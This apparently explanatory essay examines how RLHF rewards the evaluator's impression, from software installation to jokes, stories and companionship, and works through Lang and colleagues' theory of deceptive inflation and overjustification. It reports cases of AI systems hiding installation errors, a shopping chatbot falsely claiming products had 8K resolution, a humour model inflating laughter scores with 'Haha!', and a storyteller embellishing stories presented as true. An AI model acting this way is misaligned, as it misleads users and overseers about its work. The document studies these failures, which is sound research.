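# When the evaluator's impression is part of the task: outcome and appearance in writing, design, persuasion and user satisfaction

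## Two roles an evaluator's impression can play

Developers train many AI systems on judgements of their work, made by a person or by a second AI model standing in for one. Training then makes well-rated work more likely. AI safety researchers have long worried that a system can raise its ratings by making its work look better without improving it, or even while making it worse. That worry assumes that the work's quality doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. The assumption is doubtful for a large share of what people ask of AI systems. A poem, a page layout, a persuasive speech or a pleasant conversation succeeds partly by making an impression. Writing tasks alone make up over 40% of interactions with language models, according to *Beyond Correctness* (2025).

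Cleaning is a task where the assumption holds. In Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, an AI safety researcher, imagines being a child whose parents want the house cleaned. The child would rather go out and play, so the child sweeps the dirt under the couch. The parents see a bare floor and are pleased. Their pleasure matters only because a bare floor usually indicates a clean house. If they lift the couch, they will change their minds, and everyone will agree that they were wrong. In a task like this, the impression serves only as evidence of the outcome.

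A joke is different because amusing the listener is at least part of its purpose. The listener's impression is therefore part of the result, not just evidence of it. Amusement is still distinct from laughter, which is a sign of amusement that an observer can record. That sign can mislead, since people laugh politely at jokes that bore them.

### How training turns judgements into rewards

A reward is a number used in training to rate a piece of behaviour. A policy is the system's probability of taking each possible action in each situation. For a language model, an action is producing the next piece of text. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the system receives more reward on average.

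When a question has a known answer, a simple program can compute the reward, giving 1 for a match and −1 for anything else. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes this rule before turning to writing, where no such rule exists. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) illustrates the difference with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. Judging which poem is better is unlike answering a factual question, such as who the president of the United States is.

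For tasks like the poem, the reward comes from the judgement of an evaluator, who may be a person or a model. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response evaluators would prefer. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well.

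The usual reward model gives each response a single score, r. It treats the probability that an evaluator prefers response A to response B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and if one response leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices people made. Some newer reward models write a critique before they give a verdict, as *RightDiff* (2026) explains, but they too learn from recorded preferences.

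This formula contains only the evaluators' choices, with nothing about the work itself or the reasons for choosing. If evaluators tend to pick the response that sounds more confident, confidence earns a higher score, whether it comes from better research or from leaving out the doubts. If they pick the one that made them smile, making them smile earns a higher score too. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for evaluators who see only part of what happened. Such evaluators compare what they believe took place, so RLHF favours the policy whose results look best to them. Emmons, a co-author, adds in the interview that there would be no problem if things were always exactly as good as the human thinks they are.

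The choices are also weaker evidence than they might seem. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response in a preference dataset may be wrong, because it only has to beat the alternatives, which may all be wrong too. Some ratings may not reflect any impression. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator rated the same minimal greeting 10, 50 and 100.

### Eight tasks compared

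The table places eight tasks in rough order, from those where the impression is only evidence to those where it is most of the result. The last column lists things that an evaluator who only looks at the finished work will usually miss.

| Task | How much of its success lies in the impression | What the evaluator cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Software installation | None: the program runs or it does not | Whether a clean log means no errors or hidden ones |
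| Factual summary | A little: it should be clear and easy to read | What it leaves out or gets wrong, without the original to hand |
| Legal brief | Some: it has to persuade a court, but with real law | Whether the cited cases exist and support the argument |
| Web page | A good deal: visitors should like it and find their way around | Whether it works on other devices or with a screen reader |
| Sales pitch | Most of it for the seller, very little for the buyer | Whether the product does what the pitch promises |
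| Eulogy | Most: it should comfort the mourners and bring the dead person to mind | Whether the stories are true, and how the family will take them |
| Poem | Nearly all | Whether the lines are someone else's, and how it reads the tenth time |
| Companionship | Nearly all, within a single conversation | What months of such conversations do to the person's life |

In Lang and colleagues' installation example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can run the second installation with a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention that software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or tried it and hid the failure. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will rate this log above one that shows an error message, and training will teach the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this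 kind of behaviour deceptive inflation.

An evaluator judging a factual summary can often look up the missing information, but may not do so. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that many teams collecting preference data leave the criteria of judgement open, especially when the annotators are experts. Each annotator then decides whether to open a cited source. In a sales pitch, the hidden information can concern the customer's main reason for buying. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on how satisfied simulated customers were at the end of the chat. The chatbot then told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did.

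Even the bottom rows of the table have an entry in the last column. A poem can have requirements that anyone could check, such as a word limit, so *RLMR* (2025) scores creative writing with one model that judges its quality and another that checks whether it followed the instructions. For companionship, *Echo-N1* (2025) describes a reward model that judged how human a reply sounded without seeing the conversation around it. The chatbot trained on its scores sounded very natural but stopped making logical sense. A reward model that could see the context gave a better balance. A pleasant conversation may be mostly a matter of impression, but a single reply is poor evidence of how pleasant the whole conversation will be.

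The two roles often occur together within one task. On the labelling form for *TasteRoute* (2026), a project on AI-generated video, annotators rate each clip on such things as motion artefacts and whether it followed the instructions. These ratings use the annotator's impression as evidence of defects in the clip. Annotators also rank the clips, after an introduction explaining that there is no correct answer and that they should choose what they would rather receive. The ranking measures the annotator's liking itself, which is what the developers want to know.

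### Who judges, for whom, and when

When a law firm writes a brief, a partner might grade it, a judge will read it, and the client will live with the ruling. The partner is the evaluator, the judge is the audience, and the client is the beneficiary, meaning the person whose interests the work is meant to serve. Talking about "the human" in RLHF can obscure the fact that these may be different people. Sometimes one person fills all three roles, as when someone asks a chatbot for a joke and clicks thumbs-up. When different people fill them, any impression that is part of the result is the audience's, and the evaluator's impression is only evidence of it.

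Training a model for humour can go badly wrong because of that gap. In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) trained a language model to be good-humoured in everyday office conversations with a second model. Another model acted as the audience by continuing the conversation from the partner's side, and the humour reward depended on how likely its reply was to begin with laughter. In a test over 500 conversations, adding "Haha!" to the end of the trained model's line raised the log-probability of laughter by 6.36 on average, equivalent to a more than 500-fold increase in probability. The score also rose after the partner had laughed, regardless of what the trained model had contributed.

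Larson stripped laughter cues such as "Haha!" from the text that the audience model scored, but also notes that they may add to people's amusement. The tests involved no human ratings, so it is unknown whether the cues only raised the model's scores or would also have pleased a real audience. An earlier blog experiment, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, had one human reader. It trained a small model to write jokes that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored highly. The scores rose, but the post's comment on the top joke was "I'm not nearly as amused as GPT-4.1 is."

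Depending on their instructions, human evaluators can report their own impressions or estimate those of the audience. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries ranked responses by their own opinions and values, without a rubric, so each was in effect a small audience. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), the participants in a dialogue rated it, and outside annotators then rated it as if they had been the users. The outside annotators were estimating someone else's impression, but their scores would look the same as the participants' in a training set.

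Moving the evaluator closer to the audience also has a drawback. Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who wrote a prompt should also compare the responses. Using somebody else may guard against sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, but then the person the response was written for no longer judges it.

The beneficiary is the easiest to forget, because they may never see the work, as when a client never reads the brief. There can also be several beneficiaries with different interests. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* defines being genuinely helpful as benefiting both "the operators and users" that its Claude models deal with, where operators are businesses that build products on the model. A shop that runs a sales chatbot and the customer who talks to it may both be beneficiaries, and they may want different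 things from the pitch.

Even when one person fills all these roles, their verdict can change over time. Liang and colleagues had people shop with the help of chatbots and rate them on a five-point scale, first right after deciding and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for a chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction, but barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, for one trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, followed eight people in their ordinary use of chatbots and asked them to reconsider their ratings an average of about 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. The sample is very small, but the decline is consistent with the one Liang and colleagues found for the chatbot trained on immediate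 satisfaction.

In the shopping study, the later rating is plainly the better guide because the buyers had since learned a new fact. The case is harder when someone loves a poem in the evening and finds it sentimental the next morning without having learned anything new. One could prefer the morning's opinion by appealing to considered judgement, which a person reaches with time, attention and the relevant facts. One could also hold that the evening's pleasure was real and that the poem had already succeeded.

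There are four main answers to what "outcome" should mean in tasks like these. The first is to count experience as part of the outcome, so that a listener's amusement is included in the objective among other things that matter. The second is to treat the impression as the whole outcome, so that a poem succeeds if it pleases its reader. The third is to use a suitable judge's response, so that a poem is as good as an attentive and well-informed reader would find it. The fourth is to ask how the impression was produced, and to object when it depends on something the audience would reject if they found out.

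## Counting experience as part of the outcome

The first answer keeps the usual analysis of deceptive inflation but counts more things as results, including a reader's pleasure as well as, say, the truth of the story that caused it. Whether this works depends on how Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation. Their definitions compare how good a course of events is with how good the evaluator thinks it is. That comparison can still be made when part of the goodness lies in the evaluator's own experience, but it leaves a gap.

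### From states to apparent returns

Lang and colleagues describe a task as a sequence of states. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including the parts nobody is observing. Each state has a reward, and the true return, G, is the sum of these rewards, with later ones possibly counting for less. The rewards represent what the evaluator cares about, whether or not the evaluator could write it down.

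The agent sees the states, but the evaluator sees only observations, such as lines in a log. Two different states can produce the same observation. When a sequence of observations comes in, the evaluator forms a belief, B, which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might lie behind it. The observation return is the average of the true returns of these possibilities, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks they are:

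G_obs = sum over possible sequences of (believed probability × G).

Suppose a log could come from work worth 10 or from work worth 0, and the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely. The observation return is then 5, whatever the work was actually worth. The model allows any probabilities that add up to one, however unreasonable, so it covers gullible evaluators as well as suspicious ones.

The evaluator chooses between two pieces of behaviour as the usual reward model assumes, except that G_obs replaces the score. A developer who wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything, and who collects unlimited comparisons, will recover G_obs (up to a constant) and mistake it for G. Reinforcement learning then favours the policy with the highest average observation return, J_obs, instead of the highest average true return, J. The calculation that recovers returns from choices works only if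 observations are deterministic, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation.

Lang and colleagues prove that the two averages, J_obs and J, are equal if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. Such an evaluator may misjudge a particular log but makes no error on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the rest of their analysis concerns evaluators who don't know what the agent tends to do.

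### The two failures and the theorem

For any sequence of states, the evaluator can err in either direction:

E+ = max(0, G_obs − G), the overestimation error

E− = max(0, G − G_obs), the underestimation error

At least one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging each error over everything a policy might lead to gives the policy's average errors. The definitions compare these averages with those of a reference policy.

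A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if its average E+ and its J_obs are both higher than those of the reference policy. In the interview with Filan, Emmons says these two conditions translate an ordinary definition of deception. The first captures the false belief, and the second captures the pursuit of something other than the truth. Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent, so an agent that finds the behaviour by trial and error, and keeps it because the reward went up, still meets the definition.

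The second failure, overjustification, occurs when a policy has both a lower average E− and a lower J than the reference policy. The agent corrects an unduly low opinion of its work but does the work less well. In Emmons's continuation of the story about the child who has to clean the house, the child takes detours through the living room with a broom so that the parents will see that cleaning is going on. They learn something true, but the detours make the cleaning take longer and interrupt the parents' television watching.

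Lang and colleagues compare the policies that RLHF favours with the truly optimal policy. They prove that if observations are deterministic and RLHF favours only policies that aren't truly optimal, each of those policies must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. Because one of the errors is always zero, E+ − E− equals G_obs − G for every sequence. Averaging over a policy gives

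average E+ − average E− = J_obs − J.

Replacing the truly optimal policy with the one that RLHF favours raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side grows. The left-hand side must grow by the same amount, which can happen only if the average E+ rises or the average E− falls. Deceptive inflation is a rise in the average E+ together with the higher J_obs, and overjustification is a fall in the average E− together with the lower J.

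The argument makes no use of what the rewards are for. They could reward working software, a quiet evening or a good laugh.

### Hidden errors and unwanted logs

Lang and colleagues' Example A is the installation task with the suppressed error messages. The agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1 and a working copy of CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt reduces the payoff by 5, or by 5 + r if the agent hid the error messages, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes concealment.

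Suppose that the attempt succeeds half the time and that r is 1. The average true return is 3.5 for trying with normal logging and 3 for trying with the errors hidden. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. If the evaluator thinks these explanations equally likely, the evaluator values the log at −2, although a hidden failure is worth −5. Hiding errors therefore has an average observation return of 4.5, an average overestimate of 1.5. RLHF favours hiding errors because 4.5 is more than the 3.5 for normal logging.

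Suspicion only partly protects the evaluator. In this case, RLHF stops favouring concealment once the evaluator thinks the chance that a silent log hides a failure is above 5/(5 + r), or about 83%. But if success is unlikely, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, and a suspicious evaluator will mistake the silent log for a concealed failure. RLHF then favours overjustification, which here means making an attempt that will probably fail, with full logging, just to show that nothing is hidden.

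In Example B, an agent installs Python and can then stop or try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation produces no message under normal logging. The agent can ask for a long log, which proves that the installation worked, but the evaluator "prefers not to see" it. Compared with stopping after Python, a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one is worth −1. The long log reduces the value of a success by r.

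Lang and colleagues simulated both examples with an artificial evaluator and r set to 1. They compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs.

| Example and chance of success | Evaluator's belief on seeing no message | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | Failure of ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Try CUDA with normal logging | Try CUDA and hide errors | Deceptive inflation | Try CUDA and hide errors |
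| A, 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Stop after the drivers | Try CUDA with normal logging | Overjustification | Stop after the drivers |
| B, 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Try NumPy with normal logging | Stop after Python | Both | Try NumPy with normal logging |
| B, 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Try NumPy with normal logging | Try NumPy with the long log | Overjustification | Try NumPy with normal logging |

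In the third row, the agent does nothing about NumPy and benefits from the evaluator's optimism, which leads to an average overestimate of 4.5. This also counts as overjustification because the best policy is slightly underestimated, and stopping early removes that underestimate. Knowing the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. In Example A, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so how much the evaluator values each outcome can't be inferred from the evaluator's choices.

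The penalty in Example B reflects the annoyance of having to look at a long log. The log does no harm to NumPy, but Lang and colleagues subtract the penalty from the true return, just as they subtract one for a failed installation. The theorem applies without any change. The evaluator can see the log on the screen and judges the annoyance correctly, so it counts in the model as a real loss instead of an error of judgement. By the same reasoning, pleasure can raise the true return.

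### A story that improves on the truth

Lang and colleagues don't work out a case in which pleasure makes up much of the return, but their definitions extend to one easily. Imagine a chatbot that tells people stories and presents them as true. The following formula, which is not in their paper, gives the true return of a story:

G = v·T + X.

T is 1 if the story is true and 0 if it isn't. X is the reader's pleasure, and v is how much the truth of the story is worth to the reader, in the same units as pleasure and never below zero. The reader is also the evaluator. The reader knows X, having felt it, but can't check T and believes with probability b that the story is true. The observation return is then v·b + X, and the evaluator's error is

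G_obs − G = v·(b − T).

X drops out because more pleasure raises the true return and the observation return by the same amount. Giving the reader more pleasure is therefore a real improvement, not inflation. The hidden part can still be inflated. The reader overestimates it by v·b when the story is false and underestimates it by v·(1 − b) when the story is true. This all assumes that people don't misjudge their own experience, which is open to dispute.

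Now suppose the chatbot can choose between an honest, true version of a story and an embellished, false one. The reader believes both equally firmly, but gets 4 units of pleasure from the honest version and 7 from the embellished one. The true returns are v + 4 for the honest version and 7 for the embellished one. Because the reader believes both, the apparent returns are v + 4 and v + 7. The embellished version therefore looks better by 3, and RLHF always favours it, however much truth is worth to the reader.

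| Worth of truth, v | Honest version: true return, observation return | Embellished version: true return, observation return | Truly better version | Overestimate of the embellished version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9, 9 | 7, 12 | Honest | 5 |
| 2 | 6, 6 | 7, 9 | Embellished | 2 |
| 0 | 4, 4 | 7, 7 | Embellished | 0 |

If v is above 3, the honest version is optimal and serves as the reference policy. Embellishing is then deceptive inflation, because it raises both the overestimation error and the observation return above those of the honest version. The reader loses v − 3 as a result. This is the same problem as the hidden error message, and including pleasure in the objective does not excuse it.

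Overjustification can also occur when experience counts as part of the outcome. Suppose that v is 5 and that something astonishing really happened. A plain account gives the reader 6 units of pleasure, but the reader thinks there is only a 20% chance that it is true. Its true return is 11 and its observation return is 7. If the chatbot added dates, documents and the names of witnesses, the reader would be convinced but somewhat bored, and the pleasure would fall to 4. Both returns would then be 9. RLHF favours the documented version because its observation return is 2 higher, even though its true return is 2 lower. The added documentation plays the same role as the long log in Example B.

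A reader can also be selectively wary, trusting stories less when they are suspiciously entertaining. If v is 5 and the reader fully believes the honest version, RLHF stops favouring the embellished version once the reader gives it less than a 40% chance of being true.

### When deceiving the reader is the best policy

When v is between 0 and 3, the embellished version has the higher true return, because the reader cares about truth but the extra pleasure is worth more. Embellishing is then the optimal policy and therefore its own reference policy. Since it can't cause more overestimation than itself, it doesn't count as deceptive inflation. The theorem doesn't apply, because it covers only suboptimal policies. The reader still holds a false belief about something that matters to them, and thinks the story is better than it is.

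A small change in v can also change whether the definition applies. At a v of 3.1, the reader overestimates the story by 3.1, and the chatbot meets the definition of deceptive inflation. At 2.9, the overestimate is almost as large, but the chatbot no longer meets the definition because a different version is now better once the pleasure is counted.

At v = 0, the measured error is zero. The reader still believes a false story, but the definitions count only errors about the return, and truth no longer contributes to the return. This restriction is deliberate. In a thought experiment Emmons described to Filan, an agent could improve people's beliefs about what is on page 79 of a phone book by reading it aloud. Nobody would call the agent deceptive for not doing so, and the restriction keeps such facts out. It also means that falsehoods about subjects the reader doesn't care about aren't counted.

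An optimal policy can mislead even when the objective doesn't include anyone's pleasure. Lang and colleagues give an example in their appendix with four outcomes, where the best and second best look alike to the evaluator. An agent that tries for the best will probably get the worst, so the sensible choice is to try for the second best. If the best and second best are worth 10 and 6, an evaluator who thinks them equally likely credits the agent with 8 when the true value is 6. Lang and colleagues conclude that whether a policy misleads is in principle independent of whether it is suboptimal. In their example, though, the overestimate is a by-product of a sensible decision, and few people would blame the agent for it, whereas the storyteller has told the reader something untrue.

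One way to close the gap is to compare the chatbot's policy with the others available to it. The chatbot could tell the embellished story and admit that it made parts up. Suppose the reader's pleasure stays at 7. With v at 2, the story has a true return of 7 with or without the admission, but without it the story looks as if it were worth 9. Both policies are optimal. The chatbot that keeps quiet commits deceptive inflation when compared with the one that admits the invention, but not when compared with itself. The definition gives no settled answer when optimal policies tie like this, but the deception shows up in at least one of the possible comparisons. It escapes the definition completely only where the admission would spoil some of the fun, that is, where the pleasure depends on the belief.

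### Choosing another reference policy

A more direct repair is to use the honest storyteller as the reference policy. Embellishing then counts as deceptive inflation for every v above zero, because it always increases both the overestimate and the observation return. At v = 0 there is still no overestimate, so there is no inflation.

Emmons says in the interview with Filan that an earlier version of Lang and colleagues' definition let people use any reference policy they liked. The team dropped this option because the choice can change the definition's meaning so much that it felt like "too much power". A badly chosen reference policy would give misleading results. For instance, nearly any useful agent would look deceptive compared with a policy that spends all its time informing people. Emmons does think there is room for other sensible reference policies. One might help in a case Filan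 raised, where a truly optimal policy might inform people so well that an ordinary agent looks deceptive by comparison.

Filan also asked whether the theorem would still hold with a different reference policy. Emmons believed that it wouldn't, since the proof relies on the reference being optimal, but was careful to say that this was not a considered answer. Filan suggested finding a small counterexample as an exercise for listeners. Three true stories are enough, with v at 5:

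- The reader believes a plain story and gets 4 units of pleasure from it. Its true return and its observation return are both 9.
- The reader believes a livelier story and gets 5 units. Both returns are 10.
- The reader gets 8 units from an incredible story but gives it only a 20% chance of being true. Its true return is 13 and its observation return is 9.

RLHF favours the livelier story, which is not the best one. The reference policy here is the plain story, which is certainly an honest choice. The livelier story causes no overestimation, so it isn't deceptive inflation. Its true return is higher than the plain story's, so it isn't overjustification either. RLHF has therefore gone wrong without either failure occurring, and Emmons was right.

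As part of their theorem, Lang and colleagues first prove a lemma that holds for every reference policy that is truly better than the policy under examination but looks worse. If v is above 3, the lemma still applies to the honest storyteller. If v is below 3, the honest storyteller is truly worse, so only the definition still applies.

Most of the remaining cases are covered if the reference is the policy with the highest true return among those that never lead the evaluator to overestimate anything. RLHF may favour a policy that looks better than this reference. If that policy causes any overestimation, it counts as deceptive inflation, because the reference causes none. If it causes none, its true return can't be higher than the reference's, so it must look better by reducing underestimation. It is then either a case of overjustification or exactly as good as the reference. With this reference,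 embellishment counts as deceptive inflation whenever truth has any value to the reader, and the livelier of the three true stories counts as overjustification because the reference is now the incredible one.

The drawback is that deceptive inflation no longer implies a loss. With v at 2, the embellishing chatbot deceives the reader and also gives them the highest true return available. Someone who still objects has to argue either that 2 is too low a value for truth or that deception is wrong for reasons the return doesn't include.

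The new reference policy may also not exist. Emmons discusses a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of a person who, for some odd reason, concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. With an evaluator like that, there may be no useful policy that avoids overestimation. One could then measure a policy's error without a reference policy. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), which builds on the work of Lang and colleagues, defines a policy's evaluation error as J_obs − J. For the embellished story this equals v, with no jump at 3. Evaluation error is a good measure of how wrong the evaluator is, but it doesn't reliably show who is responsible, since the refrigerator robot would have a large evaluation error too.

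### Putting the reader's mind into the model

The formula for the story relies on pleasure being part of the state. Lang and colleagues, however, assume a "stateless" evaluator, who has fixed values, a fixed way of interpreting each observation, and no moods that the agent's behaviour could change. To count the reader's pleasure, we have to expand the state to include the reader's frame of mind as well as the text so far. The mathematics allows this, because a state may contain anything, but we then need a rule for how each new sentence changes the reader's mood.

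The enlarged model shows a danger that the simple formula leaves out. Readers observe their own mood as well as the text, so their mood can influence what they believe. A reader charmed by the first page may trust the second more readily. In the formula, a rise in X would then raise b. The pleasure still cancels out of the error, since the reader knows how much of it there is, but it can now make a false story more believable.

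*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models the moods of a person giving feedback. In its main example, a person reads a language model's output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and passes through internal states, such as being happy, frustrated or amused. Each state can depend on the whole history up to that point, and the reward at any moment depends on both the text and the current state. The learning system has no access to these states and gets only noisy feedback, which can come partway through the text as well as at the end. Treating the entire history as one state would make the difficulty of learning grow exponentially with the length of the text, and much of the paper presents algorithms that avoid this.

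Kausik and colleagues can therefore represent a story that drags in the middle and delights at the end, but they leave out any hidden fact about the world that the reader might get wrong. Their reward is the person's satisfaction, with no separate belief to compare with the truth. Lang and colleagues model the belief without the mood, and a model of the embellished story would need both.

Pleasure also stops cancelling when the evaluator is not the reader. A hired annotator has to guess how much the audience will enjoy a story, and the guess can be wrong. If Y is the annotator's estimate, the error becomes

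G_obs − G = v·(b − T) + (Y − X).

The second term allows a new kind of inflation, in which the work looks more enjoyable than it is. The "Haha!" that raised the laughter score in Larson's experiment may be an example. Errors in the two terms can also offset each other. An annotator who overrates a story's truth by 2 and underrates its charm by 2 makes no error by Lang and colleagues' measure, because it counts only the net error in the return.

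Evaluators' beliefs about the agent can also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines people's beliefs about the abilities of the agent that will learn from their choices. In its human study, priming people with information beforehand changed both these beliefs and their preferences. Preferences based on a wrong idea of the agent's abilities can lead to suboptimal policies, even if the evaluator fully understands the work. The study did not train a model with RLHF on the preferences it collected.

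### Finding out what truth is worth

How we judge the storyteller depends on v, the value the reader places on truth, but we can't learn v from ordinary comparisons. The reader believes both versions completely, so v adds the same amount to each observation return and cancels out of the difference. By the usual formula, the reader will prefer the embellished version about 95% of the time whether v is 5, 2 or 0. A developer therefore can't tell from these choices whether a reader would feel cheated or wouldn't mind.

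Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, provide the tools for analysing this problem. The earlier model assumed that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of states, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic. They think people are more likely to think in terms of features, such as whether a story is scary or a program is simple. The true return is calculated by multiplying each feature's actual strength by how much the person likes it, then adding the results. The observation return is calculated the same way, but with the strengths the person believes the features have. The earlier model is a special case of this one.

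Subtracting one sum from the other gives the error, and any feature whose strength the person judges correctly cancels out of it. This is the general form of the result for pleasure. The new model also covers people who see everything but don't understand it, such as a mathematician who reads every line of a proof and misses the mistake.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, the whole objective is to please a child called Alice with stories. Children in the example care about four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice hears four stories with different mixtures of these features and rates them −3, 1, 0 and 4. Solving the resulting four equations shows that she values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. Four ratings are enough to work out what pleases her because the example takes as known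 how strongly Alice believes each feature to be present in each story, and because the mixtures differ enough for the equations to have only one solution.

A related example uses blocks of computer code instead of stories, and one of the features is a security vulnerability. One block is vulnerable, but the evaluator thinks none are. The ratings therefore don't show how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, so an inferred objective that rewards them would fit the ratings as well as the correct one. Adding a block whose vulnerability the evaluator notices solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the other one. The evaluator must sometimes believe that a harmful feature is present, but doesn't have to notice it every time.

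For the storyteller, this means including some stories that the reader knows to be false. Suppose the reader compares the honest version with the embellished one after learning that the latter is untrue, and still gets 7 units of pleasure from it. The exposed story now appears to be worth 7, and the honest one v + 4. The formula predicts that the reader will choose the honest version about 88% of the time if v is 5, 27% if v is 2 and 5% if v is 0. This comparison therefore distinguishes the three readers, who had looked identical before.

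To use such choices, the developer also needs to know what the reader believed about each story, and the system needs information about which stories are true. Lang and Forré suggest that a capable AI model could supply both. Its internal representation of the full facts would provide the actual features, and a copy prompted to imitate a typical human evaluator would provide the believed ones. They describe parts of this as speculative and did not test it.

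Even a perfect version would stop the chatbot from embellishing only for readers who value truth at more than 3. For other readers, embellishment has the higher true return, so the chatbot would continue.

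## Letting the impression be the outcome

The second answer keeps only the impression in the objective. In the storytelling example, this means setting v to zero, which makes inflation impossible because the reader has nothing left to be wrong about. People who hold this view consider the definition complete. They think a joke has succeeded once the listener is amused, and that it makes no sense to look for a truer result.

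### Why stop at the impression

A person who believes that a program is installed can be wrong, because the belief is about the computer. But if the purpose of a joke is to amuse, it succeeds when the listener is amused, even if a critic points out that it is old and badly told and the listener agrees.

Hedonists about well-being extend this reasoning to everything that is good for a person. Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, explains well-being as how well a life is going for the person living it. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in its own right. Hedonism is the best-known of the mental-state theories, on which only experience affects well-being directly. A mental-state theorist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize improves someone's life, but only because of its effect on the winner's state of mind (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Experience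 Machine*). By the same reasoning, a poem can benefit its reader only through what the reader experiences.

Some writers judge literature by its effect on readers without limiting that effect to pleasure. *LLMs and Literature*, an essay defending AI-generated writing, proposes that good writing makes people think or feel, and that the best does both. A disturbing story can meet this standard by making people think. The essay compares a text to a sunset over a lake, which can move people although nobody intended it to. Its author also reports having such reactions to AI-written work while knowing that an AI wrote it.

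Defenders of consumer choice start from the client's authority. A client who orders a birthday verse to make an aunt laugh has decided what the verse is for, so a poet who delivers a meditation on ageing has failed. In economics, consumer sovereignty is the principle that consumers' choices should determine what gets produced, whatever experts think is good for them. The closest view in AI research is that an AI system serves a person well if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this the "preferentist" approach and argue against it, though they consider it the dominant practice.

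The same respect for choice supports a complaint about paternalism. Suppose a reader loves sentimental poems, but the developers train their model to write austere ones because a panel of critics prefers them. The reader loses a pleasure and nobody else gains much. The developers can defend this only by claiming to know better than the reader what the reader should enjoy. The complaint would stand even if the critics had excellent taste, which is open to doubt.

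But hedonists and defenders of choice can disagree. A client may ask for a bleak poem that will give them no pleasure, now or later. A hedonist has to say that a cheerful poem would be better for them, but supplying one would override their choice.

The client's authority doesn't always make the impression the outcome, either. Someone who commissions a eulogy may want the stories in it to be true. If the writer invents them and the client is satisfied only because they seem true, the client hasn't received what they ordered. Telling the client that satisfaction is enough would also be paternalistic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those reasons often concern something other than the client's own reaction. The argument from choice therefore supports this second answer only where the client wants nothing but an impression,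 as people often do when they ask for a joke.

### From being amused to giving a rating

Even for a joke, a developer has to make further assumptions to treat ratings as the outcome. The rater has to be the audience, because anyone else's judgment is a guess about the audience's reaction, like that of the model that stood in for a listener in Larson's experiment.

The rating also has to come at the right time. A few seconds may be enough for a joke, but a eulogy should still comfort the family weeks later. The buyers in Liang and colleagues' shopping study were disappointed only later. Even someone who counts only impressions, and not the product itself, has to count that disappointment.

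Finally, people have to report their experience accurately. Training usually uses judgements that people make afterwards, often by comparing two responses. These judgements depend on memory, so they can be wrong even if, perhaps, nobody can be wrong about being amused in the moment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several colleagues studied this kind of judgement using pain, where it is fairly clear which of two experiences is worse.

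### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to keep one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In a longer trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15 °C. This was still unpleasant, though less so for most of them. The researchers varied the order of the trials and the hand used in each. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one.

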